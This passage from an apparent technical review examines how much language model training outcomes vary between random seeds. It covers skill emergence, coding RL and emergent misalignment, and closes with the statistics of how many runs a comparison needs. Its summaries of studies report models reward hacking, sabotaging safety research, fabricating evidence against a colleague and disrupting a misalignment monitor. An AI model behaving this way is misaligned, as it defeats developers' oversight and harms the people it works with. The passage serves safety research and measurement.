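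A simple calculation shows how learning a skill earlier and learning it more reliably can be one effect. Suppose that finding the pattern follows the waiting-time law for rare events from ergodic theory, with the same small chance at every step. If the average wait is τ steps, the probability that a run has found the pattern after T steps is

1 − e^(−T/τ)

A Pythia run lasts 143,000 steps. With an average wait of 100,000 steps, 76% of runs learn the skill before training ends. If a larger model has four times as many heads, and each has the same independent chance of learning the skill, the average wait falls to 25,000 steps and 99.7% of runs learn it. Ten runs per size are too few to check whether the chance per step is constant, but the calculation matches the overall pattern in the Pythia models.

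Average learning times can mislead when only some runs learn a skill. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the median among successful runs is never later than the median for all runs, and can be much earlier. If only 40% of runs learn a skill before training ends, the median for all runs falls after the end of training, however early those 40% learned it.

A random date would matter less if developers could predict it. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tried this for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Attention to the previous token develops first, so Dong used it as an early sign. After fitting the method to five Pythia models, Dong estimated when induction arrived in six other models. The median error was 5%, or between 4.4% and 13% depending on how arrival was defined. Six models are a small test, and the method gives a date only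 after training has begun. It could still narrow the forecast for a particular run, which knowing p can't do.

### Whether larger models leave less to chance

For a fixed skill, results usually vary less between runs when the model is larger. All the Pythia runs with at least 160 million weights learned to complete the string, the cluster of failed runs in the counting task disappeared at the largest widths and depths, and the larger Qwen2.5 model succeeded with a data mix that produced both successes and failures in the smaller one.

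Harder skills may then replace the easier ones as those that only some runs acquire. In most runs with models about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights), the model still had not learned to work out who received something. In Dong's experiments with small transformers, a skill appeared only once the model had learned every part of the mechanism behind it, and the wait grew with the number of parts it still had to learn. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that doubling the number of items in a list made the median learning time of successful runs four to six times as long.

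The waiting-time formula illustrates what this could mean for hypothetical runs of 100,000 steps in which a larger model finds every pattern ten times as fast as a smaller one.

| Average wait in the smaller model | Smaller models that learn the skill | Larger models that learn it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 99.995% | 100% |
| 100,000 steps | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 million steps | 10% | 63% |
| 10 million steps | 1% | 10% |

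The larger model learns the second skill reliably, but whether it learns the third is as uncertain as whether the smaller model learned the second. If skills of every difficulty are equally common, models of every size have the same number of uncertain skills, but scale does remove the randomness if few hard skills are left to learn.

Skills seem to appear in quite a stable order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They ranked the tasks by when each model reached a fixed accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order, although the times at which models reached that accuracy varied. The study compared different recipes rather than repeated runs of one, so the correlation does not measure the effect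 of the seed. But if the order holds across recipes, developers may be able to predict which skills a larger model will acquire next, and therefore which are likely to depend on chance.

Larger models can also have less predictable outcomes. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while a shortcut moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Every question in the training data fitted both rules, though other sentences in the data favoured the correct one. On sentences where the rules differ, the scores of 80 three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so a forecast of 70%, though reasonable for the three-layer models, would have been badly wrong for all of them.

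Late discovery explains this split less naturally than it explains the string task. Both groups of six-layer models had learned a rule that answered all the training questions, so the training error provided little signal for correcting the wrong rule. More training would probably fix a run that was late, but not one that had learned the shortcut. Researchers could tell these cases apart by continuing the failed runs for several times their normal length.

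Researchers could test whether scale removes randomness or only shifts it to harder tasks. They could choose a large set of tasks ranging from easy to hard, train perhaps 20 runs at each of several model sizes, and count the tasks that between 10% and 90% of runs at each size learn. Larger models would leave less to chance if the count fell towards zero, but the randomness would only have shifted if the count stayed steady while the tasks in it became harder. The set would have to include tasks far too hard for the smaller models, or the count would fall simply because the largest models had learned every task.

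## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs: how much behaviour differs

The small models that learned to turn statements into questions had seen only questions that fitted both of two possible rules, and models with different seeds sometimes learned different rules. The same can happen to large language models in the last stages of training, which use far less data than pre-training. That data can't cover every situation in which people will later use the model.

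### How narrow training can have broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model often uses requests paired with answers, and each training step makes those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains the model on rewards for its own attempts. In the simplest version of the method used below, the model attempts one problem several times, and training makes the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward more probable and the rest less probable.

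Suppose a share q of attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The average push towards the rewarded behaviour is proportional to

q(1 − q)

The variance of a pass/fail reward is largest when half of the attempts succeed, about 250 times smaller when one in a thousand does, and zero when none or all do. Training can't reinforce a behaviour that the model never produces. A behaviour that starts out rare spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and chance events early in a run affect when the quick phase begins.

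Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the developers wanted, for example by passing a programming problem's tests without solving the problem. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code. The training examples contain no such answers, so nothing in training directly controls how often they occur.

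### Coding scores in repeated runs

Skills that the reward targets can be very repeatable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on programming-contest problems. Under their strictest reward, a program had to pass every test. Looser rewards counted only tests with short inputs, which slow programs can also pass. They trained models of both sizes with three of these rewards, using three seeds for each combination of size and reward.

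After 6,000 steps, the larger models solved 61.7% of problems when the reward ignored tests with inputs of 1,000 characters or more, and 61.6% when it counted every test. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.5 and 0.2 points, respectively, compared with about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the smaller models.

The two rewards led to different kinds of failure, however. On hard problems, the larger models had these results:

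| Type of failure | Loose reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Program too slow or short of memory | 17.3 ± 1.3% | 8.7 ± 0.9% |
| Wrong answer or crash | 37.5 ± 0.7% | 49.0 ± 3.3% |

The 8.6-point gap in the first row is about nine times its standard error, so three seeds are more than enough to establish it. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the gap.

Much of the small spread in the first row may come from random sampling of answers rather than from training. Zheng and colleagues normally tested these models with ten answers to each of 123 hard problems. If they did so here, sampling alone could produce standard deviations of up to 1.1 and 0.8 points, nearly as large as those they measured. Only the 3.3-point standard deviation for wrong answers clearly exceeds what sampling could produce (1.4 points), and a standard deviation from three runs is a rough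 estimate.

All runs of a given model size started from the same fine-tuned model, so the results don't include random variation from earlier training stages. The team probably stopped at three seeds because of the compute required, as a full run of the larger model used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for about 44 hours.

### Insecure code with two seeds

The evidence on misaligned behaviour is much less consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure content from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. They measured the effect of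 the insecure content as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

With two seeds per model, the effect was significant on both seeds in two models, on one seed in three and on neither in six. The twelfth model has a result for only one seed. Here are six of the models, with p-values (the probability of an effect at least this large in either direction if insecure code made no difference):

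| Model | First seed | Second seed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
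| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | No effect |

The figures don't support reading "inconsistent" as "depends on the seed". Llama-3.1-70B's first seed gave a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, which implies a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the second seed's result is equally precise, test noise alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the seeds about 14% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, it would do so about half the time.

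The largest gap between seeds, 1.36 points, belongs to DeepSeek-V3.1, which counts as consistent because both of its effects are large. The clearest sign that a seed mattered comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as showing no effect. Its two results point in opposite directions, and test noise would produce such a gap only about once in 200 comparisons. (With 11 models to compare, the chance of finding at least one such gap is about 5%.)

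For nine models, the p-values let us compare the gaps between seeds with test noise, assuming the two results for each model are about equally precise. Across these models, the gaps are only just larger than test noise would explain, and nearly half of the evidence comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This comparison probably overstates the noise because both seeds were tested on the same 240 prompts, so real differences between seeds may be somewhat larger than it suggests.

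Counting significant results also discards most of the information. Among the 11 models with two seeds, 7 of 22 results were significant. If every model had the same 32% chance of a significant result on each seed, we would expect about one model with two significant results, five with one and five with none. The actual counts were two, three and six, which are too close to these to show that the models differ in susceptibility, although the effect sizes clearly show that they do.

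Across the 11 models, the standard deviation of those sizes was about 1.2 points between models and typically about 0.5 points between two seeds of one model, including test noise. The choice of model and its settings therefore accounts for roughly five-sixths of the total variance. The training data mattered even more. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned on the same test.

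The seed can also affect how far into training misalignment appears. The researchers looked for the last saved copy of each model that showed no significant effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was at step 8 of 40 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped at step 20 might therefore get an apparently safe model from the first seed and a misaligned one from the second, even though both runs had the same outcome by the end. These step numbers depend on the same significance cut-off, so the difference between seeds may be smaller than it looks.

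### When reward hacking leads to misalignment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack rewards in the company's RL environments became broadly misaligned and, among other things, sabotaged safety research. Outsiders don't have those environments or the model weights, so Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two families of open models, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They described this work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

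The models learned about loopholes in the coding environment either from a prompt that described them and asked the model not to use them, or from earlier training on about 70,000 synthetic documents about them. The team ran two seeds for each of four models trained on the documents. All four Olmo runs learned to hack, and none of the four GPT-OSS runs did. When the prompt described the loopholes instead, all four models learned to hack under most settings, though one Olmo run later stopped hacking.

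Whether a run learned to hack thus depended mainly on the recipe, and runs that differed only in their seed had the same outcome. The Olmo models started from an earlier stage of training, before their developers had taught them to behave as assistants, so the difference between the Olmo and GPT-OSS results doesn't show that something about GPT-OSS itself prevents hacking.

Misalignment followed less regularly. These are the four runs that learned to hack from the documents:

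| Run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first test shown, the model works as a trading assistant and gains influence if a human colleague is caught breaking the rules, so it has a reason to fabricate evidence. In the second, the model has a chance to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misalignment.

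The two smaller models have similar averages but very different scores on one test. The average weights all six tests equally, so the 26-point gap on that test adds only 4.3 points to the difference between the averages. The second seed scored higher on three other tests, which reduces the difference by 1.5 points, to 2.8. The 26-point gap would still matter to someone working with the first model.

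If each percentage comes from about 100 conversations, the standard error of the 26-point gap is about 7 points, so test noise is very unlikely to explain it. The gaps of 10 and 6 points between the larger models could easily be noise. For most models, Golechha and colleagues also chose by hand a saved copy from shortly after hacking peaked to test, which may have added some variation.

In a further experiment, run by accident, the smaller Olmo model got both the documents and the descriptions in the prompt. This time the model trained with the first seed framed its colleague in 44% of conversations, and the one trained with the second did so in 71%. The first seed had looked worse under the other recipe, so there is no reason to think either seed is bad in general.

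Even the high average for the first 7B model is hard to attribute to hacking, because a comparison model trained in the same way but with the loopholes closed also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The increase over this baseline was clearly significant only for the larger model.

RL without documents or hints gave a different result again. In 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B found loopholes on their own in a wide range of coding environments and became frequent reward hackers, but they scored close to zero on the same six kinds of misalignment test. The exception was that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test, which it had also done before training. Both models did become misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples.

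Emergent misalignment was strong at Anthropic, patchy at the AI Security Institute and nearly absent in these last runs, but the three projects used different models, environments and ways of introducing the loopholes. A developer could in principle learn to predict how such differences in recipe change the result, so the variation between projects doesn't show that emergent misalignment is random, as is sometimes assumed. Only the pairs of runs that share a recipe are evidence about chance, and there are few of those.

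### Treating the run as the unit

Jose and Stastny (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *Shallow Beliefs*, with four or five RL runs per recipe. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on programming problems with faulty tests. Some models were first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, in the hope that a model with this belief would learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways.

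The documents had the opposite effect. The researchers combined ten measures of misalignment into one score per run. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The two ranges don't overlap, so the p-value is 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs.

The error bars in Jose and Stastny's main graph pool the test results from all runs of a recipe. They point out that this can understate the variance between runs. In the earlier example, pooling made the error for recipe B thirty times too small. Jose and Stastny also run a stricter analysis, with one score per run, and still find a difference between the recipes.

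Judging from the ranges, the standard deviation between runs was roughly 0.09 with the documents and 0.05 without, or 15% to 20% of the typical score. If the score lies between 0 and 1, test noise could contribute at most 0.04, so at least the runs with documents seem to have really differed.

These scores cover only runs that learned to hack. Misalignment did not rise in the runs that never did, so a forecast for a new run also needs the probability that it learns to hack within the 24 training steps. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Hacking began later and less reliably in runs without them, so a new run of that kind is harder to predict than the narrow range of 0.25 to 0.36 suggests.

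The four runs with documents apparently all continued from a single document-trained model, so any chance effect of that model's training would have carried over to all four. To conclude that such documents generally increase misalignment, one would want several document-trained models, even with only one or two RL runs from each.

Results also differed between recipes when the prompt during RL described hacking as acceptable. Jose and Stastny found that the models learned to hack but stayed about as aligned as models that had never hacked. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models.

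### Hundreds of runs from many recipes

A study with many more runs isn't necessarily more informative about seeds. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports 602 runs of methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example across different wordings of a question. Africa and Mani applied these methods to models they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave, and measured how much the rate of misbehaviour changed.

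The standard deviation of the change was often larger than its mean, but this will happen when the mean is near zero, even if the runs are consistent. The spread also includes differences between the seven models and seven methods. The models with up to 20 billion weights had five seeds each, but the two with 70 billion had only one, so variation between seeds can't be measured for those two.

Because the sizes varied so much, Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell. This was 72% for emergent misalignment, 63% for reward hacking and only 25% for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes. The 72% share could arise if 72% of the recipes always reduced misbehaviour and the rest always increased it. A developer who knew the recipe could then predict the direction every time, so the share does not establish a 72% chance that a new run will improve.

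The same ambiguity affects the statistics. The p-value for emergent misalignment, below one in ten million, treats all 160 runs as independent. If the five seeds of each recipe always agreed, there would be only about 32 independent results, and the p-value would be about 0.02. The correct p-value is probably between these two.

Some individual methods gave far more uniform results. One method, which compares the model's internal activity on two versions of a prompt, reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by 55 points on average, and increased sycophancy in 18 of 20. For this method, the training recipe largely determines the direction of the effect, though the size may vary with the seed.

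They also excluded runs in which the first fine-tuning failed to make the model misbehave. This exclusion is reasonable in a study of how to change misbehaviour, but it removes part of the variation a forecaster would want to know about.

### What two to five seeds can show

Two seeds can show that chance matters if the tests are precise enough, as with the smaller Olmo model, where the two seeds gave 65% and 39%. A few seeds can also establish a large difference between training recipes, such as the one between loose and strict coding rewards.

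Two to five seeds are too few to measure the spread of results reliably. If results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation may plausibly be up to 30 times the one calculated from two runs, six times the one from three, and nearly three times the one from five. Such small samples also often miss rare outcomes. If one run in five went badly wrong, two seeds would miss it 64% of the time and five seeds 33% of the time, so agreement between two seeds is weak evidence that a recipe is safe.

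### Whether untrained behaviour really varies more

Across repeated runs, coding scores had a spread of half a point while misalignment rates had a gap of 26 points, which suggests that behaviour outside the training distribution is much less predictable than trained skills. Image classifiers showed a milder version of this, with accuracy varying more on drawings than on photographs. But the comparison is unfair in some ways. Misalignment tests often use about 100 conversations, which alone gives a standard error of up to 5 points, and test noise could explain most of the gaps between seeds in the insecure-code experiment.

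A fair comparison would test the same kind of model on the same questions with equal precision, and vary only whether training had settled the answer. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this, although it was designed for another purpose. The paper studies midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which a model reads documents about how it should behave. In the main task, the model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew.

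Some of their fine-tuning examples are ambiguous, because the charter and the lowest price lead to the same choice. In others the two conflict, and the example follows the charter. The team then tested each model on 3,000 decisions where the charter and the lowest price conflict.

They checked the effect of chance by repeating the fine-tuning to make five sets of models from the same midtrained versions of Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google. They present the outcome as a graph without giving figures for the spread, and most of their other results come from one seed. Their control models offer a rough substitute. These models read only unrelated text in midtraining, in different amounts, so there is no obvious reason for them to favour the charter to different degrees. For the version with 27 billion weights, they followed it this often:

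| Unrelated text (tokens) | After ambiguous examples | After examples that follow the charter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 40% | 97% |
| 19 million | 32% | 97% |
| 50 million | 26% | 97% |
| 190 million | 43% | 96% |

The results after ambiguous examples (first column) have a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, compared with half a point after the other examples (second column). The first column shows no steady trend, and test noise should be only about 1 point. The second column varies less partly because a rate of 97% has little room to vary. But on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the results after ambiguous examples are still more than twice as variable. The 12-billion-parameter version gave similar results, from 18% to 29% after ambiguous examples and from 95% to 98% after the others.

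This is decent evidence that behaviour can vary more when training leaves it open, and that the variation remains even when the tests are precise. But the amount of unrelated text also varied between the models, so the result doesn't cleanly measure the spread between seeds, and four models is a very small sample.

The theory of a single basin suggests why this might happen. A weight varies more across runs where the sides of the basin are shallower. Charter-following examples push every run towards the same choice in a conflict, but ambiguous examples don't, so small random differences between runs can accumulate.

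Very little data can push a model towards one behaviour. Baines and colleagues took GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open model that had read documents about the charter, and fine-tuned it on 8,192 ambiguous examples. The resulting model followed the charter in 90% of conflicts. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the lowest price instead, the model followed the charter in only 13%. The two models gave nearly the same answers when asked about the charter in conversation. If 2% of the data can reverse a behaviour, a developer can probably control it, but a few stray examples could also change it without anyone noticing.

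Behaviour can be consistent across runs even in situations far from the training data. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and the models that learned to hack without documents or hints scored near zero on almost every misalignment test. Runs seem to differ most when training leaves several ways of behaving open and the model has no strong existing tendency towards one of them.

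## Forecasts made before training, and the number of runs needed to test them

If the recipe largely determines whether a model misbehaves, a careful reader of the training data should be able to forecast the result without running the training. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for fine-tuning in *Alignment Forecasting*. For each question, they gave the forecaster a language model, a set of training examples and a kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, and asked for the probability that fine-tuning the model on those examples would make the misbehaviour more common.

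The team collected over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Some datasets are deliberately flawed, such as business advice that always flatters the user. Others contain harmless factual answers, or ordinary conversations with some flawed examples mixed in.

### Measuring a rise in misbehaviour

To measure the actual outcomes, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of misbehaviour. Each question has exactly one misaligned option. They sampled 20 answers per question and compared the share of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning.

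With 4,000 answers, a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant, and almost any fine-tuning moves a model's answers a little. So the rise also had to exceed

m + K × s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the same model trains on six harmless sets of factual answers. They chose K separately for each model, so that at most 5% of harmless fine-tunes would count as a rise.

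The forecasting system was developed on 12 weaker models and tested on five stronger ones, using nine datasets that were not used to develop it. Misbehaviour rose in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%.

### How good the forecasts were

Language models forecast poorly when shown 100 of the training examples and asked for the probability of a rise. Chen and colleagues scored forecasters by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a rise gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The 17 language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models that forecast the effect of fine-tuning on themselves scored 0.45.

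Their own system splits the work. One language model samples the data and writes a short report on any bad patterns. Another rates how coherently the data push a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. A formula then gives the probability p:

log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96R + 2.40B − 0.50C − 0.19M

R is how often this misbehaviour rose in earlier fine-tunes, C is the rating for this misbehaviour, B is the dataset's highest rating for any misbehaviour, and M is how often the model misbehaved before fine-tuning. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, p is 12%. B and C nearly always rise together, and a dataset one standard deviation above average on both gets a forecast of 48%. (The minus sign on C is a side effect of this overlap, and dropping C does not make the forecasts worse.)

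The Brier score in this table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a rise and 0 otherwise, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 0.50 | 0.173 |
| R and M only, without reading the data | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
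| Full system | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The full system's probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for language models asked directly. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the full system from the same four numbers, but its probabilities were so far off that a constant forecast of 22% would have had a better Brier score.

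The system's forecasts show real skill, but much of it comes from knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common. A developer choosing between datasets needs to know which will cause a given misbehaviour, and reading the data raised the AUROC on this task from 0.70 to 0.80. The system is much weaker at telling models apart, because only M depends on the model and its effect is small. Yet about 40% of the variation in outcomes remained after Chen and colleagues accounted for the effects of the misbehaviour, the dataset and the model. Some of that is presumably due to particular combinations of model and data, and some to chance.

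### One run per forecast

Chen and colleagues report no repeated fine-tunes, so each outcome describes one trained model, not an average over seeds. They estimated that sampling the answers again would change 2.2% of the outcomes. That estimate covers only the variance within a run. Their allowance for drift covers a little of the variance between runs, since the six harmless runs differ partly by chance, but nobody knows how many outcomes a new seed would reverse.

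One run of each recipe is enough to test whether the forecast probabilities are calibrated. If misbehaviour rises in 30% of the runs with a forecast of 30%, those forecasts are right on average. But, as with the consistency-training runs, this doesn't show whether 30% of the recipes always cause a rise or each recipe causes one in 30% of its runs.

Chance also limits how good the score can get. If a share p of a recipe's runs show a rise, the best possible forecast is p, which has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). If a fifth of the test cases were equally likely to go either way depending on the seed, no forecaster could expect an average score below 0.05. Repeating each fine-tune once with a new seed would give an estimate of this limit. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the estimate is half the share of test cases on which they disagree. All 426 test cases come from 27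 fine-tuned models, so the repeats would take only 27 more runs.

With so few models, the AUROC is less certain than its standard error of about 0.026 suggests. That error is calculated as if the 426 cases were independent, but each model supplies 15 or 16 of them. Across 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does in conversation. Removing the examples the system flagged as suspect made misaligned choices rarer, but had no clear benefit in 1,500 simulated conversations per model. The study covers only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time. In reinforcement learning, lucky early attempts change what the model trains on later, which probably makes outcomes harder to forecast from the data.

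### Signals inside the model and early in training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast from the model's internal activity instead. They run the untrained-on data through the model, average its internal state over the examples, and add a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions. This imitates the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights. They tried it on data that look harmless but shift a model's preferences, with these results for Qwen3-14B:

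| Favourite named by the model | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts are close, one has the right direction but is far too low, and one has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on neutral data also nearly eliminated New York City from the answers, so ordinary drift probably overwhelmed the effect of the special data. The method took about 450 seconds of computing, while fine-tuning took 1,700 to 2,500. But Wang and colleagues report the best result from a range of multiples, and a developer who didn't yet know the outcome might have chosen a different multiple. The method also gives a single rate and doesn't indicate how much runs will differ.

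An option that takes less compute is to start the run and look for early signs of trouble. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on insecure code did 93% of their task learning, on average, before any misalignment appeared. A model can therefore have nearly finished learning its task and still look safe. Because of the same delay, stopping early would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs that became misaligned, while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

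Internal measurements may not give an earlier warning. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the model's internal representations drifted back and forth throughout fine-tuning, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

Checks made during training also have to be precise. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) classifies a saved copy of a model as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to 72 questions (at least five) are misaligned. A model with a true rate of 10% would give fewer than five misaligned answers, and so pass, about 14% of the time.

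### Why more responses cannot replace runs

Testing any forecast about a recipe takes repeated runs, and asking one model more test questions can't replace them. Suppose that models from one recipe misbehave in 20% of conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. After 10,000 conversations with one model, a tester knows that model's rate to within about 0.4 points. But that rate typically differs from the recipe's mean by 5 points, and more conversations with the same model can't show whether it is above or below the mean. Twenty runs with 100 conversations each take a fifth as many conversations and give the mean to within about 1.4 points.

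Statisticians call the thing that has to be repeated independently the unit of replication. For claims about a training recipe, that unit is the run. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts it, 200 evaluation questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds". *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) likewise treats saved copies of a model, and further training that starts from them, as repeated measurements of the original run.

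Repeating a recipe with only the seed changed also shows how much results can differ without any improvement to the recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call these repeat runs their control condition.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether recipe A has a higher average score than recipe B. The number of runs needed for each recipe is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ²

- σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, which the formula assumes is equal for both.
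- Δ is the smallest true difference between the two means that the developer wants to be able to detect.
- z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, which gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good recipes.
- z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that the test detects a true difference of Δ in 80% of cases.

The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between two averages of n runs, σ√(2/n). The observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting Δ = (z₁ + z₂)σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

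With σ = 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each recipe, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference about 98. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. (The formula relies on the bell curve and is slightly too optimistic for small samples. An ordinary t-test would need 17 runs rather than 16.)

These numbers are realistic. Verma (2026) calls this calculation a "variance budget" in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* and reports a spread of about 5 points between seeds in the book's reinforcement learning runs. Many published improvements are about 2 points and are measured with one to three seeds. After applying the budget to the book's earlier results, Verma retracted a claim, based on a single seed, that a compressed 4-bit version of a model trained as well as the 16-bit version.

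Reducing the spread can take less compute than adding runs, because n depends on σ². Verma found that the 4-bit version had about a third of the spread, which cut the number of runs needed for one comparison from 56 to six or seven. Establishing such a difference in spread also takes a fair number of runs. With three runs of each version, chance alone would make one standard deviation at least three times the other about 20% of the time.

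The developer also has to know σ before starting. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating it with a pilot of about ten seeds. Even then, the true σ could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so if the calculation gives 16 runs, the number actually needed could be anywhere from 8 to 53.

The same guide uses a paired comparison, in which both recipes run with the same seeds. If the scores of runs that share a seed have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ. This helps only if a seed that gives one recipe an above-average score tends to do the same for the other. The one-bit experiments suggest that even a tiny change to a recipe can remove most of this correlation. In the experiments on recalling names and values, however, runs with the same seed tended to succeed or fail together.

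When outcomes are bimodal, comparing means takes a very large number of runs. The example recipe whose models misbehave either always or never has a standard deviation of 46 points, so detecting a 5-point change in its mean would take about 1,300 runs per recipe.

### What five runs against five can prove

A handful of runs is too few to check whether the results follow a bell curve, but an exact permutation test does not require that they do. If recipes A and B are equivalent and each is run five times, the labels are arbitrary, so all 252 ways of dividing the ten results into two groups of five are equally likely. The evidence of a difference is strongest when every run of one recipe beats every run of the other. This happens in two of the 252 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided test is 2/252, or about 0.008.

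| Runs per recipe | Ways to divide the results | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

A comparison of three training runs with three others can never reach the usual 5% significance level, however large the difference. A comparison of five with five can, but not if the developer tests for ten kinds of misbehaviour and applies the usual correction for multiple tests, which requires a p-value below 0.005 for each.

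Jose and Stastny compared four runs with five and reported a p-value of 0.008, which comes from the same kind of count. Nine results can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and theirs was the most extreme. When they left out the test in which the model can disrupt a monitor, the p-value doubled to 0.016.

A t-test can produce a much smaller p-value from the same data, but only because it assumes the results follow a bell curve. That assumption is probably harmless for coding scores that vary by half a point, but it is plainly wrong for behaviour that some runs acquire and others do not.

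### Ruling out a rare failure

A developer may care less about the mean than about the chance that a run goes badly wrong. If a share f of runs fail, the probability that k independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)ᵏ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
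| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five clean runs are thus compatible with a recipe that fails almost half the time. For larger k, the limit is close to 3/k.

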